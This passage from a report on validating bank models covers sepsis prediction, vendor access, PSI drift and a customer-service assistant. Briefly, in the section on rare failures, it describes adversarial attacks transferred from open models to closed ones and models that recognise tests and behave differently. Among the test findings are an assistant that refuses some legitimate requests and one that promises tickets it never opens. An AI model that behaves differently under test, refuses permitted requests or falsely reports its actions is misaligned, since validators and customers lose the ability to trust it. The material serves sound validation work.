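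A change in wording is often easier to detect than a change in quality. Suppose the old version began its reply to a question with "Yes" in 50% of runs, and the new version does so in 70%. With about 90 runs before the change and 90 after it, the validator has the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the vendor shows the probabilities of possible next words, the validator can read both percentages almost directly. But checking 20 such questions a month at the 5% level would produce one false alarm a month on average, so the threshold has to be stricter, which requires more runs.

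A test like this shows that something has changed, but not what changed or whether the assistant is now worse. The validator should treat a clear difference as a reason to rerun the full set of tests.

### Rare failures

Sample size limits any test for rare failures, and random queries are least effective when one particular input causes the failure. Suppose a fault in the language model appears only when a message contains a certain three-word phrase. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion three-word phrases. A million random 50-word messages would contain 48 million of them, or 0.0006%. Real customers do not write at random, but people trying to make the assistant misbehave also choose their words deliberately.

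A tester with white-box access can search for failures much more efficiently. Instead of guessing, the tester can use the weights to calculate which small changes to an input would push the output towards a failure. Casper and colleagues report that such methods are also better at finding inputs that look like nonsense to people but make a model fail. White-box testers can also fine-tune the model to see whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back.

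Some of this work is possible without the vendor's help, because different models share weaknesses. Testers developed several of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using an openly available model first, then trying the attacks on the closed ones. A bank's validator could do the same, but finding no successful attack would prove little, so the bank would still need hard limits such as the cap on refunds.

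Casper and colleagues describe the tools for interpreting a model's internals as imperfect and still under development, so even a validator with all the weights could miss a rare fault.

Explanations that a tester derives from queries alone can mislead, because they often fail to identify which inputs caused an output. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently than it would with customers. This is one reason Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) calls for deeper access.

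### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals' experience with a sepsis model shows how much a buyer can learn about a model from outcomes alone, and how late the buyer learns it. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, which sells electronic health-record software, offers a model that repeatedly estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the first version with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

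Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan checked this using patient records and the scores the model had produced at their own hospital. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
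|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would need to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. If they re-evaluated patients at every alert to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would need to evaluate 109 for each case.

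The model matters most for patients whom staff would otherwise treat too late. It flagged 183 sepsis patients who did not get antibiotics in time. It missed 1,709 others, of whom about 60% got antibiotics in time, leaving roughly 680 who were neither flagged nor treated in time. The model therefore caught only about one in five of the patients who most needed an alert.

Epic replied that the model could have helped those 183 patients. TechTarget reports that Epic also objected that the researchers had chosen a threshold that "casts a wide net" and had not allowed for the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases, and it would not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, however, that in a randomised study at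 MetroHealth in Cleveland, patients received antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes when staff saw the model's warnings. A model that misses most cases can still help if staff act faster on the ones it finds.

Outcomes showed that Epic's sepsis model performed badly, but explaining why required information about its development. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports two problems with how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary, and had dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already noticed, at the time they noticed it. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said the definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he did not call Epic's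 analysis wrong.

The first version also used antibiotics as an input, which resembles the hardship code in the bank's training data. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study's finding that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before their treatment began. A hospital that knew the label and the inputs could have questioned both before the model scored any patients.

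The model came out in 2018, about three years before the Michigan results, but a lack of data did not cause the delay. Michigan had about 240 sepsis cases a month, so running the model for one month without showing its alerts to staff would have put the share of missed cases at 67%, give or take six percentage points. A bank that buys a loan-default model would have to wait up to a year for similar evidence, unless the vendor can score old applications using only what the bank knew at the time.

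Epic says it began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan results appeared, and it released that version in 2022. The new model is gradient-boosted, each hospital can fine-tune it on its own patients, and it uses the current international definition of sepsis. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. The definition appeared in 2016, two years before the first model's release.

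Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the study's.

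A hospital cannot work out how to use the model locally from an average, even an accurate one. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, but Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would have to set it at 37. At these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. Wong and colleagues also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases, so a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught only about 42% of all cases. The vendor's average for the first version also hid local differences. In a study of nine hospitals, that version did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

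In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version, and 95 used the new one.

### Why vendors withhold access

Vendors have legitimate reasons to keep their models closed. A competitor could copy an expensive training method, and Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product. Even limited access can reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite researchers who worked out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returned. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally share what they learn at one with another.

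Security and privacy concerns can also limit access. Anthropic explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors. For example, details of how a filter works would help someone get around it. A credit bureau's training data contains the records of other lenders' customers, who never agreed to let the bank testing the model read them. Cen and Alur note that the EU's data protection rules can restrict what an auditor may see.

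Inspections also take up staff time. A vendor that spent two working days on an inspection for each of its 5,000 business customers would need about 45 full-time employees just for inspections.

Casper and colleagues reply that vendors can let auditors run tests while keeping the weights on their own servers, and that other industries already control leaks with confidentiality agreements and secure rooms. They add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Vendors also have a less respectable reason to refuse, since an inspection might expose poor performance or careless risk management and make them liable. A buyer cannot easily tell why a vendor refused, but can ask it to name the specific harm and propose a safer way to answer the same question. For example, a credit bureau that cannot share its borrowers' records can still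 explain how it defined default.

### What a buyer can do instead

The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 acknowledges that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. Under the guidance, sound practice still includes understanding the vendor model's design, development data and performance, monitoring the model, and comparing its outputs with outcomes. The bank can validate the model itself or hire outsiders, and it should document and evaluate any adjustments made to fit its business. The guidance does not explain how to understand data that the vendor keeps secret, and it does not apply to the assistant's language model. The bank has to combine several incomplete substitutes for the missing information.

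| Substitute | What it can add | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Contract rights to documents | Label, data sources, known limitations | Whether the documents are accurate |
| Notice of changes | Time to test a new version | Changes the vendor considers too small to mention |
| Vendor-run tests | Results that need internal access | Whether the vendor ran the right model |
| Supervised inspection | A look at data, code and records | Whatever the inspectors did not ask to see |
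| Third-party report | Expert tests with deeper access | Performance on the bank's own cases |
| Fixed version | A model that stays the same for longer | Faults it already has |
| Narrower use | Less harm from a failure | How often it fails |

The bank has the most bargaining power before it signs. The contract can require the vendor to disclose the label, the data sources and the model's known limitations, and to give notice of changes to the model, its filters and its hidden instructions. Thirty days' notice is useful only if the old version stays available throughout, so that the validator can run both versions on the same questions.

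EU law entitles some buyers to a minimum of information about a model. The AI Act regulates models and the systems built on them through separate mechanisms, as RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) notes. The provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that build it into their own systems enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. This documentation includes acceptable uses, input and output formats and, where applicable, the type and origin of the training data. It does not include the data itself or the weights, and the provider can protect its trade secrets. The documentation would help the bank's validator decide what to test, but would not show whether the assistant quotes the right fee.

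When a question needs internal access, the vendor can run the bank's tests. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors develop their tests on mock versions of the model and data, then submit them to run on the real ones. A bank could ask a credit bureau to measure the model's calibration among self-employed borrowers in the bureau's own data this way, without seeing any borrower's record. To check that the vendor used the right model, the bank can include 100 cases it has already scored through its own connection and compare the results. The bank should also assume that the vendor will keep the test cases, so it should save others for its final decision.

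Inspecting a model on the vendor's premises reveals more but costs more. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Vendors can use temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and records of every file an inspector opens. Few banks could afford such an inspection alone. If one costs $200,000, twenty banks could share it for $10,000 each. The vendor would host one team instead of twenty, but if that team missed something, all twenty banks would miss it.

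An outside evaluator's findings are limited by the access the evaluator had. Casper and colleagues argue that readers cannot properly interpret an audit's results without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used. The bank should also find out which version of the model they tested, how long they had and, given the results in Gujarat, who chose and paid them. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

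Many vendors offer a fixed version of a model, which keeps an earlier validation useful for longer. The bank should still repeat its monthly check, because the filters around a fixed model can change. If a model's weights are downloadable, the bank can keep the file, compare its hash and run white-box tests. However, such a model may perform worse than the vendor's closed model, and the weights alone do not reveal the training data.

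The bank can also give the model less to do. For fee questions, the language model could choose the relevant line of the fee schedule, while ordinary software prints the amount from that line. The assistant might still pick the wrong line, but it could no longer invent a fee. A purchased model that predicts loan defaults could decide small loans and leave larger ones to loan officers until the bank has a year of loan outcomes.

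Sometimes the bank should not buy the product. Suppose a credit bureau's default model would earn the bank $60,000 a year more than the bank's own simple formula, but the licence costs $35,000 and the extra testing costs $15,000. That leaves $10,000 to cover every risk the bank cannot inspect. Two additional defaults a year, at $7,200 each, would cost more than that.

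## From known limitations and findings to a decision

A bank can seldom resolve every doubt about a model it has built or bought, but it still has to decide whether to use the model. The validator can help with that decision by reporting which doubts matter, whom they affect and what the bank can do about them.

### Writing a usable limitation statement

Suppose the documents for the loan-default model include the warning that it "may be less accurate for some customers". That is true of every model, and no loan officer can act on it. The validator can write a better statement using the earlier calibration test, which showed that the model's estimates were poor for self-employed borrowers.

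| Part | Entry for the loan-default model |
|---|---|
| Condition | The applicant earns most of their income from self-employment |
| Evidence | 400 past loans, with 20 predicted defaults and 45 actual ones |
| Size of the effect | A default rate of 11.3% (95% interval: 8.5% to 14.7%) instead of 5%; an average loss of $100 per loan instead of a $400 profit |
| People affected | About 1,000 borrowers a year, or one in ten |
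| Control | A loan officer decides these applications from two years of tax returns, without seeing the model's estimate |
| Owner | The head of lending, who reports the results to the validator every quarter |

Other people can check these entries. For example, if a loan officer spends half an hour on each application, 1,000 applications a year take 500 hours. The validator can ask whether the lending department has that time, since without it the control won't be carried out.

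The PRA's SS1/23 asks banks to record each model's limitations in the inventory, along with its "operating boundaries", the range of data the builder used to fit it. It also makes a model's users accountable for allowing for its known limitations. Loan officers are unlikely to read the inventory, so the lending software should automatically send them the self-employed applicants.

Buyers of models often have to write these statements themselves. RMA (2024), an association of risk managers, surveyed 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at North American banks. Seventy percent said vendors' documentation fell short on assumptions and limitations, more than on any other topic.

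The validator's next step depends on who identified the limitation. If the builder declared it, for instance by stating that the model does not suit small businesses, the validator measures the effect and checks that the lending software rejects such applications. If the validator found it, as with the self-employed, they should also ask why the builder did not, because a builder who never compared borrowers by type of employment may not have compared them by region either.

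Sometimes nobody can test for a limitation. If all the bank's loans date from years of low unemployment, nobody knows how the model will perform in a recession. The report should describe the effect as unknown, because readers may take silence to mean that the model passed. The control has to limit the damage without an estimate of its size. For example, the bank could cap the total amount it lends on the model's decision alone, and lower the cap if unemployment rises by two percentage points.

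### Grading findings

Payzun and colleagues report that banks often grade results as acceptable, requiring remediation or not acceptable. To choose a grade, the validator can consider how much harm a fault does, how many people it affects, and whether anyone would notice in time to correct it. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend defining a measure for each possible failure, with a threshold for acceptable risk. The bank should set these thresholds before the tests, because people who want to launch the system will more readily accept a 20% failure rate once they have seen that result.

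Payzun and colleagues also want reports to include the worst failures. An assistant that quotes a fee $5 too low to 500 customers a month costs the bank at most $2,500 a month, even if the bank honours every quote. Revealing one customer's address to a violent former partner could be far worse, although it would barely change the assistant's average results.

The bank can approve a model if nothing needs fixing first. It can approve it with conditions if a working control contains each serious fault until the builder repairs it. Otherwise it should reject the model. It should also reject a model whose controls cost more than the model earns, or whose controls all depend on the same few overworked people.

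### A decision on the assistant

The validator has several findings about the customer-service assistant from the tests in earlier sections. Suppose the permissions test also showed that the assistant could use its credentials to open other customers' records.

| Finding | Can the bank contain it? | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The credentials open other customers' records | No, one conversation can do lasting harm | Blocks launch |
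| The assistant misses 40 of 200 requests that need a person | No, customers can type anything | Blocks launch |
| It promises tickets and does not open them | Yes, if staff open every ticket | Condition |
| It answers 52 of 400 fee questions wrongly | Yes, if ordinary software prints fees from the current schedule | Condition |
| It fails in 6 of 60 Spanish conversations | Yes, if Spanish-speaking staff take them | Condition |
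| It refuses 25 of 500 legitimate requests | Yes, by offering a phone number | Accept and monitor |
| The vendor may change its filters without notice | Partly, with monthly checks | Approval expires after six months |

The first decision is therefore to reject the system. Human review would not change this decision, because checking 50,000 conversations a month at one minute each would take more than 800 hours, and the reviewers often could not tell whose balance a reply contained.

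The digital team then restricts the credentials to the logged-in customer's records, and the validator confirms that requests for other records fail. The team also adds a rule that sends any message about a complaint, a disputed payment or a death to a person. The validator tests the assistant on 300 new requests that need a person. The bank accepts at most 2% of such requests being missed and requires the builder to prove that the assistant meets this limit, so it may miss only one of the 300. Suppose it misses one and passes.

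The new rule also sends 8% of the 45,000 ordinary questions a month to staff, which adds 3,600 conversations. If the head of customer service can't staff them, the assistant will hand customers to a queue that nobody answers, so staffing also has to be settled before launch.

The bank can now approve the assistant for six months, in English only, provided that software prints the fees and staff open the tickets. The bank should specify what would end each condition. For example, staff could stop opening tickets once the repaired tool has handled 299 test cases without a failure, which would rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

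Several people sign, each for something different. The validator signs the report and recommends a decision. The chair of the bank's model risk committee signs the approval and its conditions. The head of customer service, who owns the assistant, signs the decision to launch and accepts the remaining risk. The head of complaints signs to commit the time of the staff who will open tickets, since nobody else can. The PRA similarly separates validators, who recommend, from the authority that approves.

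### Launch pressure, renewed exceptions and weak controls

Suppose the head of customer service wants the assistant running before Christmas, when calls double, but the validator has not finished the Spanish tests or the test under heavy load. SR 26-2 allows early use of the models it covers in urgent cases, while the PRA treats early use as an exception that should be temporary and have senior management's support. The validator can propose a smaller launch that matches the completed tests, in English only and with a cap on simultaneous conversations. This is possible only if the validator has already done the tests that could block the launch, such as the permissions test, so those should come first.

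Exceptions can become permanent through renewal. If the bank grants a 90-day exception and renews it three times, it has used the model for almost a year without validating it. Renewing takes a few minutes and a repair may take weeks, so a busy manager will usually renew. The bank can make this harder by counting an exception's age from the day it was first granted, requiring a more senior signature for each renewal, and having software switch the function off at expiry unless someone signs. Without enforcement, a condition can go unmet, as JPMorgan's unfinished action plan shows. The PRA regards repeated adjustments for the same limitation as a possible sign that the model's design is flawed.

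A human reviewer is a weak control if they cannot see the error. A loan officer looking at one self-employed applicant with an estimate of 5% cannot tell that such applicants default at 11%, because the pattern appears only across hundreds of loans. Under the control in the limitation statement, the officer therefore sees tax returns but not the estimate.

The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from AI. They were just as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A bank should not assume that its loan officers will correct a biased model, though the result may not apply to errors a reviewer can look up, such as a wrong overdraft fee.

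Banks depend heavily on human reviewers. In a survey of model risk professionals by ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, 71% said their institutions used human review to control AI, but only 10% said they tested how often it made things up. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that one in five banks in another study used tools to monitor whether their reviewers were effective. Those banks tracked measures such as the number of errors reviewers detected. Firms at a roundtable of ten UK banks and building societies told Oliver Wyman (2025) that they wanted to monitor people's performance as well as the model's, with limits that trigger escalation. If 4% of replies are wrong and reviewers catch 30% of planted errors, 2.8% of replies will still be wrong after review, and the bank should base its approval on that figure.

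A validator can also unintentionally end up designing the fix. For example, the validator's challenger model may predict defaults among the self-employed better than the original, and the lending department may want to adopt it. Someone else then has to validate it, because the validator built it. For smaller repairs, the validator can set a target, such as missing no more than 2% of requests that need a person, and leave the design to the digital team.

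### What reopens a decision

When an approved system, its use or the people it serves change, the validator has to decide which tests to repeat.

| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New use | The assistant starts refunding fees | Everything that bears on refunds, including permissions and limits |
| New data | The credit bureau records missed payments differently | Data lineage and calibration |
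| New prompt or tool | The prompt tells the assistant to try to resolve complaints itself | Escalation and tickets |
| New vendor model | The vendor replaces the language model | All test cases, and the accuracy of any LLM judge |
| Drift | More borrowers are self-employed | Calibration by type of borrower, and the size of known limitations |

When a bank extends a model to a new use, the Federal Reserve advises it to consider further analysis of that use and its limitations, and to review its existing controls. A bank's own changes are the easiest to catch, because the software can block deployment of a new prompt that has no record of tests. The bank needs the regular checks described earlier to catch vendors' unannounced changes, and measurement to detect drift, a gradual change in the data or in how they relate to outcomes.

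### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) is the usual measure of drift in credit models. It compares how people were distributed across groups when the builder developed the model with how they are distributed now. If *q*ⱼ is group *j*'s share at development and *P*ⱼ its share now, then

PSI = Σ (*P*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ) ln(*P*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ).

Identical distributions give 0. Suppose the share of self-employed people among the bank's new borrowers doubles:

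| Borrowers | Share at development | Share now | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 90% | 80% | −0.10 × ln(0.80/0.90) = 0.012 |
| Self-employed | 10% | 20% | 0.10 × ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.081 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a common rule of thumb in which a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and more than 0.25 a substantial one. Under this rule, the bank would take no action. But in the calibration test, it earned about $449 on each loan to an employee and lost $100 on each loan to a self-employed borrower. If the bank makes 10,000 loans a year and loan officers are not yet reviewing the self-employed, a shift of 1,000 loans from employees to self-employed borrowers costs it about $550,000 a year.

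The rule also doesn't depend on sample size. With 1,000 new borrowers in these two groups, the PSI would exceed 0.004 by chance only about one time in twenty, so a value of 0.081 is clearly a real change. But with 100 borrowers in ten equal groups, the PSI would exceed 0.1 by chance more than a third of the time. Du Pisanie and colleagues show how to simulate a suitable threshold for any number of borrowers and groups, but they warn that in very large samples even a trivial change is statistically significant.

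Small groups can distort the PSI. A group that grows from 0.5% to 5% of borrowers adds 0.10 to it, more than the doubling of the self-employed did. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one such group can dominate the total and cause a false alarm. If a group disappears, the PSI is infinite.

Du Pisanie and colleagues discuss one alternative measure, the largest relative change in any group's share, which is 100% for the self-employed. The bank sets its own limit based on how much it could lose. This measure is also sensitive to small groups, so the bank might combine it with a minimum group size.

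Measures of this kind don't show whether the model's estimates are still right. If a recession doubles every group's default rate but the same kinds of people borrow, the PSI stays at 0. The index can also rise when nothing about the borrowers has changed, so someone has to find out why it moved. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender checks everyone's credit record for marketing purposes, and a model that counts credit enquiries then scores them all as riskier.

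The bank could calculate a PSI for the topics that customers ask the assistant about. This would reveal a surge in fraud questions, but not a change in how the assistant answers them.

### Fixed review cycles and triggers

Banks have traditionally revalidated models after a fixed period, often one to three years, with lighter reviews in between. In its October 2025 slides, the PRA warned that even monitoring every six months may be too infrequent for AI models that recalibrate themselves, because they can quickly move beyond the risk the bank accepted. It had found that firms often tied monitoring frequency to a model's risk tier but set few numerical limits in their policies. It suggested clear, measurable triggers for revalidating a model.

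The delay matters most for a system with many users. Suppose a new prompt makes the assistant miss 20% of the 2,000 customers who need a person each month. If the bank reviews the assistant every six months and the prompt could change at any time, it will find the fault after three months on average, when 1,200 customers will have failed to reach a person. A weekly sample of conversations could reveal the fault within days.

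However, triggers catch only what someone has thought to measure, so the bank still needs a scheduled review to look for other problems. The validator should also check the monitoring figures. Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey 2025* (2025), which covers 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa, found that model owners and developers do most of the monitoring. They have a reason not to report a breach that would reopen the decision.

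A trigger also needs a planned response. The PRA suggests approving fallback models in advance and, for extreme cases, having a kill switch to shut the model off. The bank could fall back on its old credit formula. With the assistant, the bank could first switch off refunds, then limit it to fee questions, and finally send everyone to staff.

Many banks seem to lack such plans. *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), a study of 44 banks by the trade publication Risk.net, reports that many do not document what they would do if one of their most important models failed. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026) covers a survey in which 230 US bankers named the area where their bank was least prepared. Kill switches were the choice of 34%, and reporting AI failures to regulators was the choice of 38%. The headline overstates these results, because a bank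 may have some measures in place even in the area where it is least prepared. One consultant told American Banker that a bank with a kill switch also has to decide who may use it, what triggers it and what takes over from the model, and should rehearse using it.

### What surveys show about validation in practice

Public data on validation come mostly from surveys in which banks describe their own practices.

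| Practice | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Models validated every year | 39% | Deloitte |
| Models validated every five years, only once or never | 27% | Deloitte |
| Respondents who say a periodic review can produce a new finding | 82% | ProSight |
| Respondents who say reviews sometimes lead to a new validation | 68% | ProSight |
| Respondents whose bank would pause a model if the problem were severe enough | 40% | ProSight |
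| Respondents whose bank never validates AI systems listed in a separate inventory | 42% | ProSight |

Many banks appear readier to record a problem than to stop using the model, and especially reluctant to drop vendors. In ProSight's survey, 96% of respondents said their bank had not ended any vendor relationships over model risk deficiencies in the past three years. Some vendors may have fixed the problems, but ProSight also points to the high cost of building a replacement. The share of respondents who said their bank lists AI systems, such as the assistant, in a separate inventory rose from 14% to 59% in a year.

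McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports that validations at the banks it surveyed rose by more than 10% in a year, and that about 80% of those banks expect more models to need validation in the next year. In RMA's 2024 survey, banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 internal validation staff and wanted 18 more. *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say* reports complaints that scarce staff spend their time on unimportant models, and McKinsey sees banks replacing scheduled validation of such models with trigger-based validation.

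McKinsey also estimates that automation can shorten validation by 30% to 50%, but in Deloitte's survey, 26% of banks reported a significant efficiency gain from automation and 36% reported no effect. Both firms advise banks on this work and may profit from interest in automation.

Little is public about how long validations take, how many are overdue, how long findings stay open or how often managers overrule validators. There is also no reliable figure for the share of models with findings. The closest comes from RMA, which reported that almost 90% of respondents had found problems through periodic reviews, though most of these said it happened less than half the time. A bank can calculate all these figures if it keeps the records. According to WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*, only one bank in the study, a specialist European lender, records and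 reviews every prompt and output of its generative AI.
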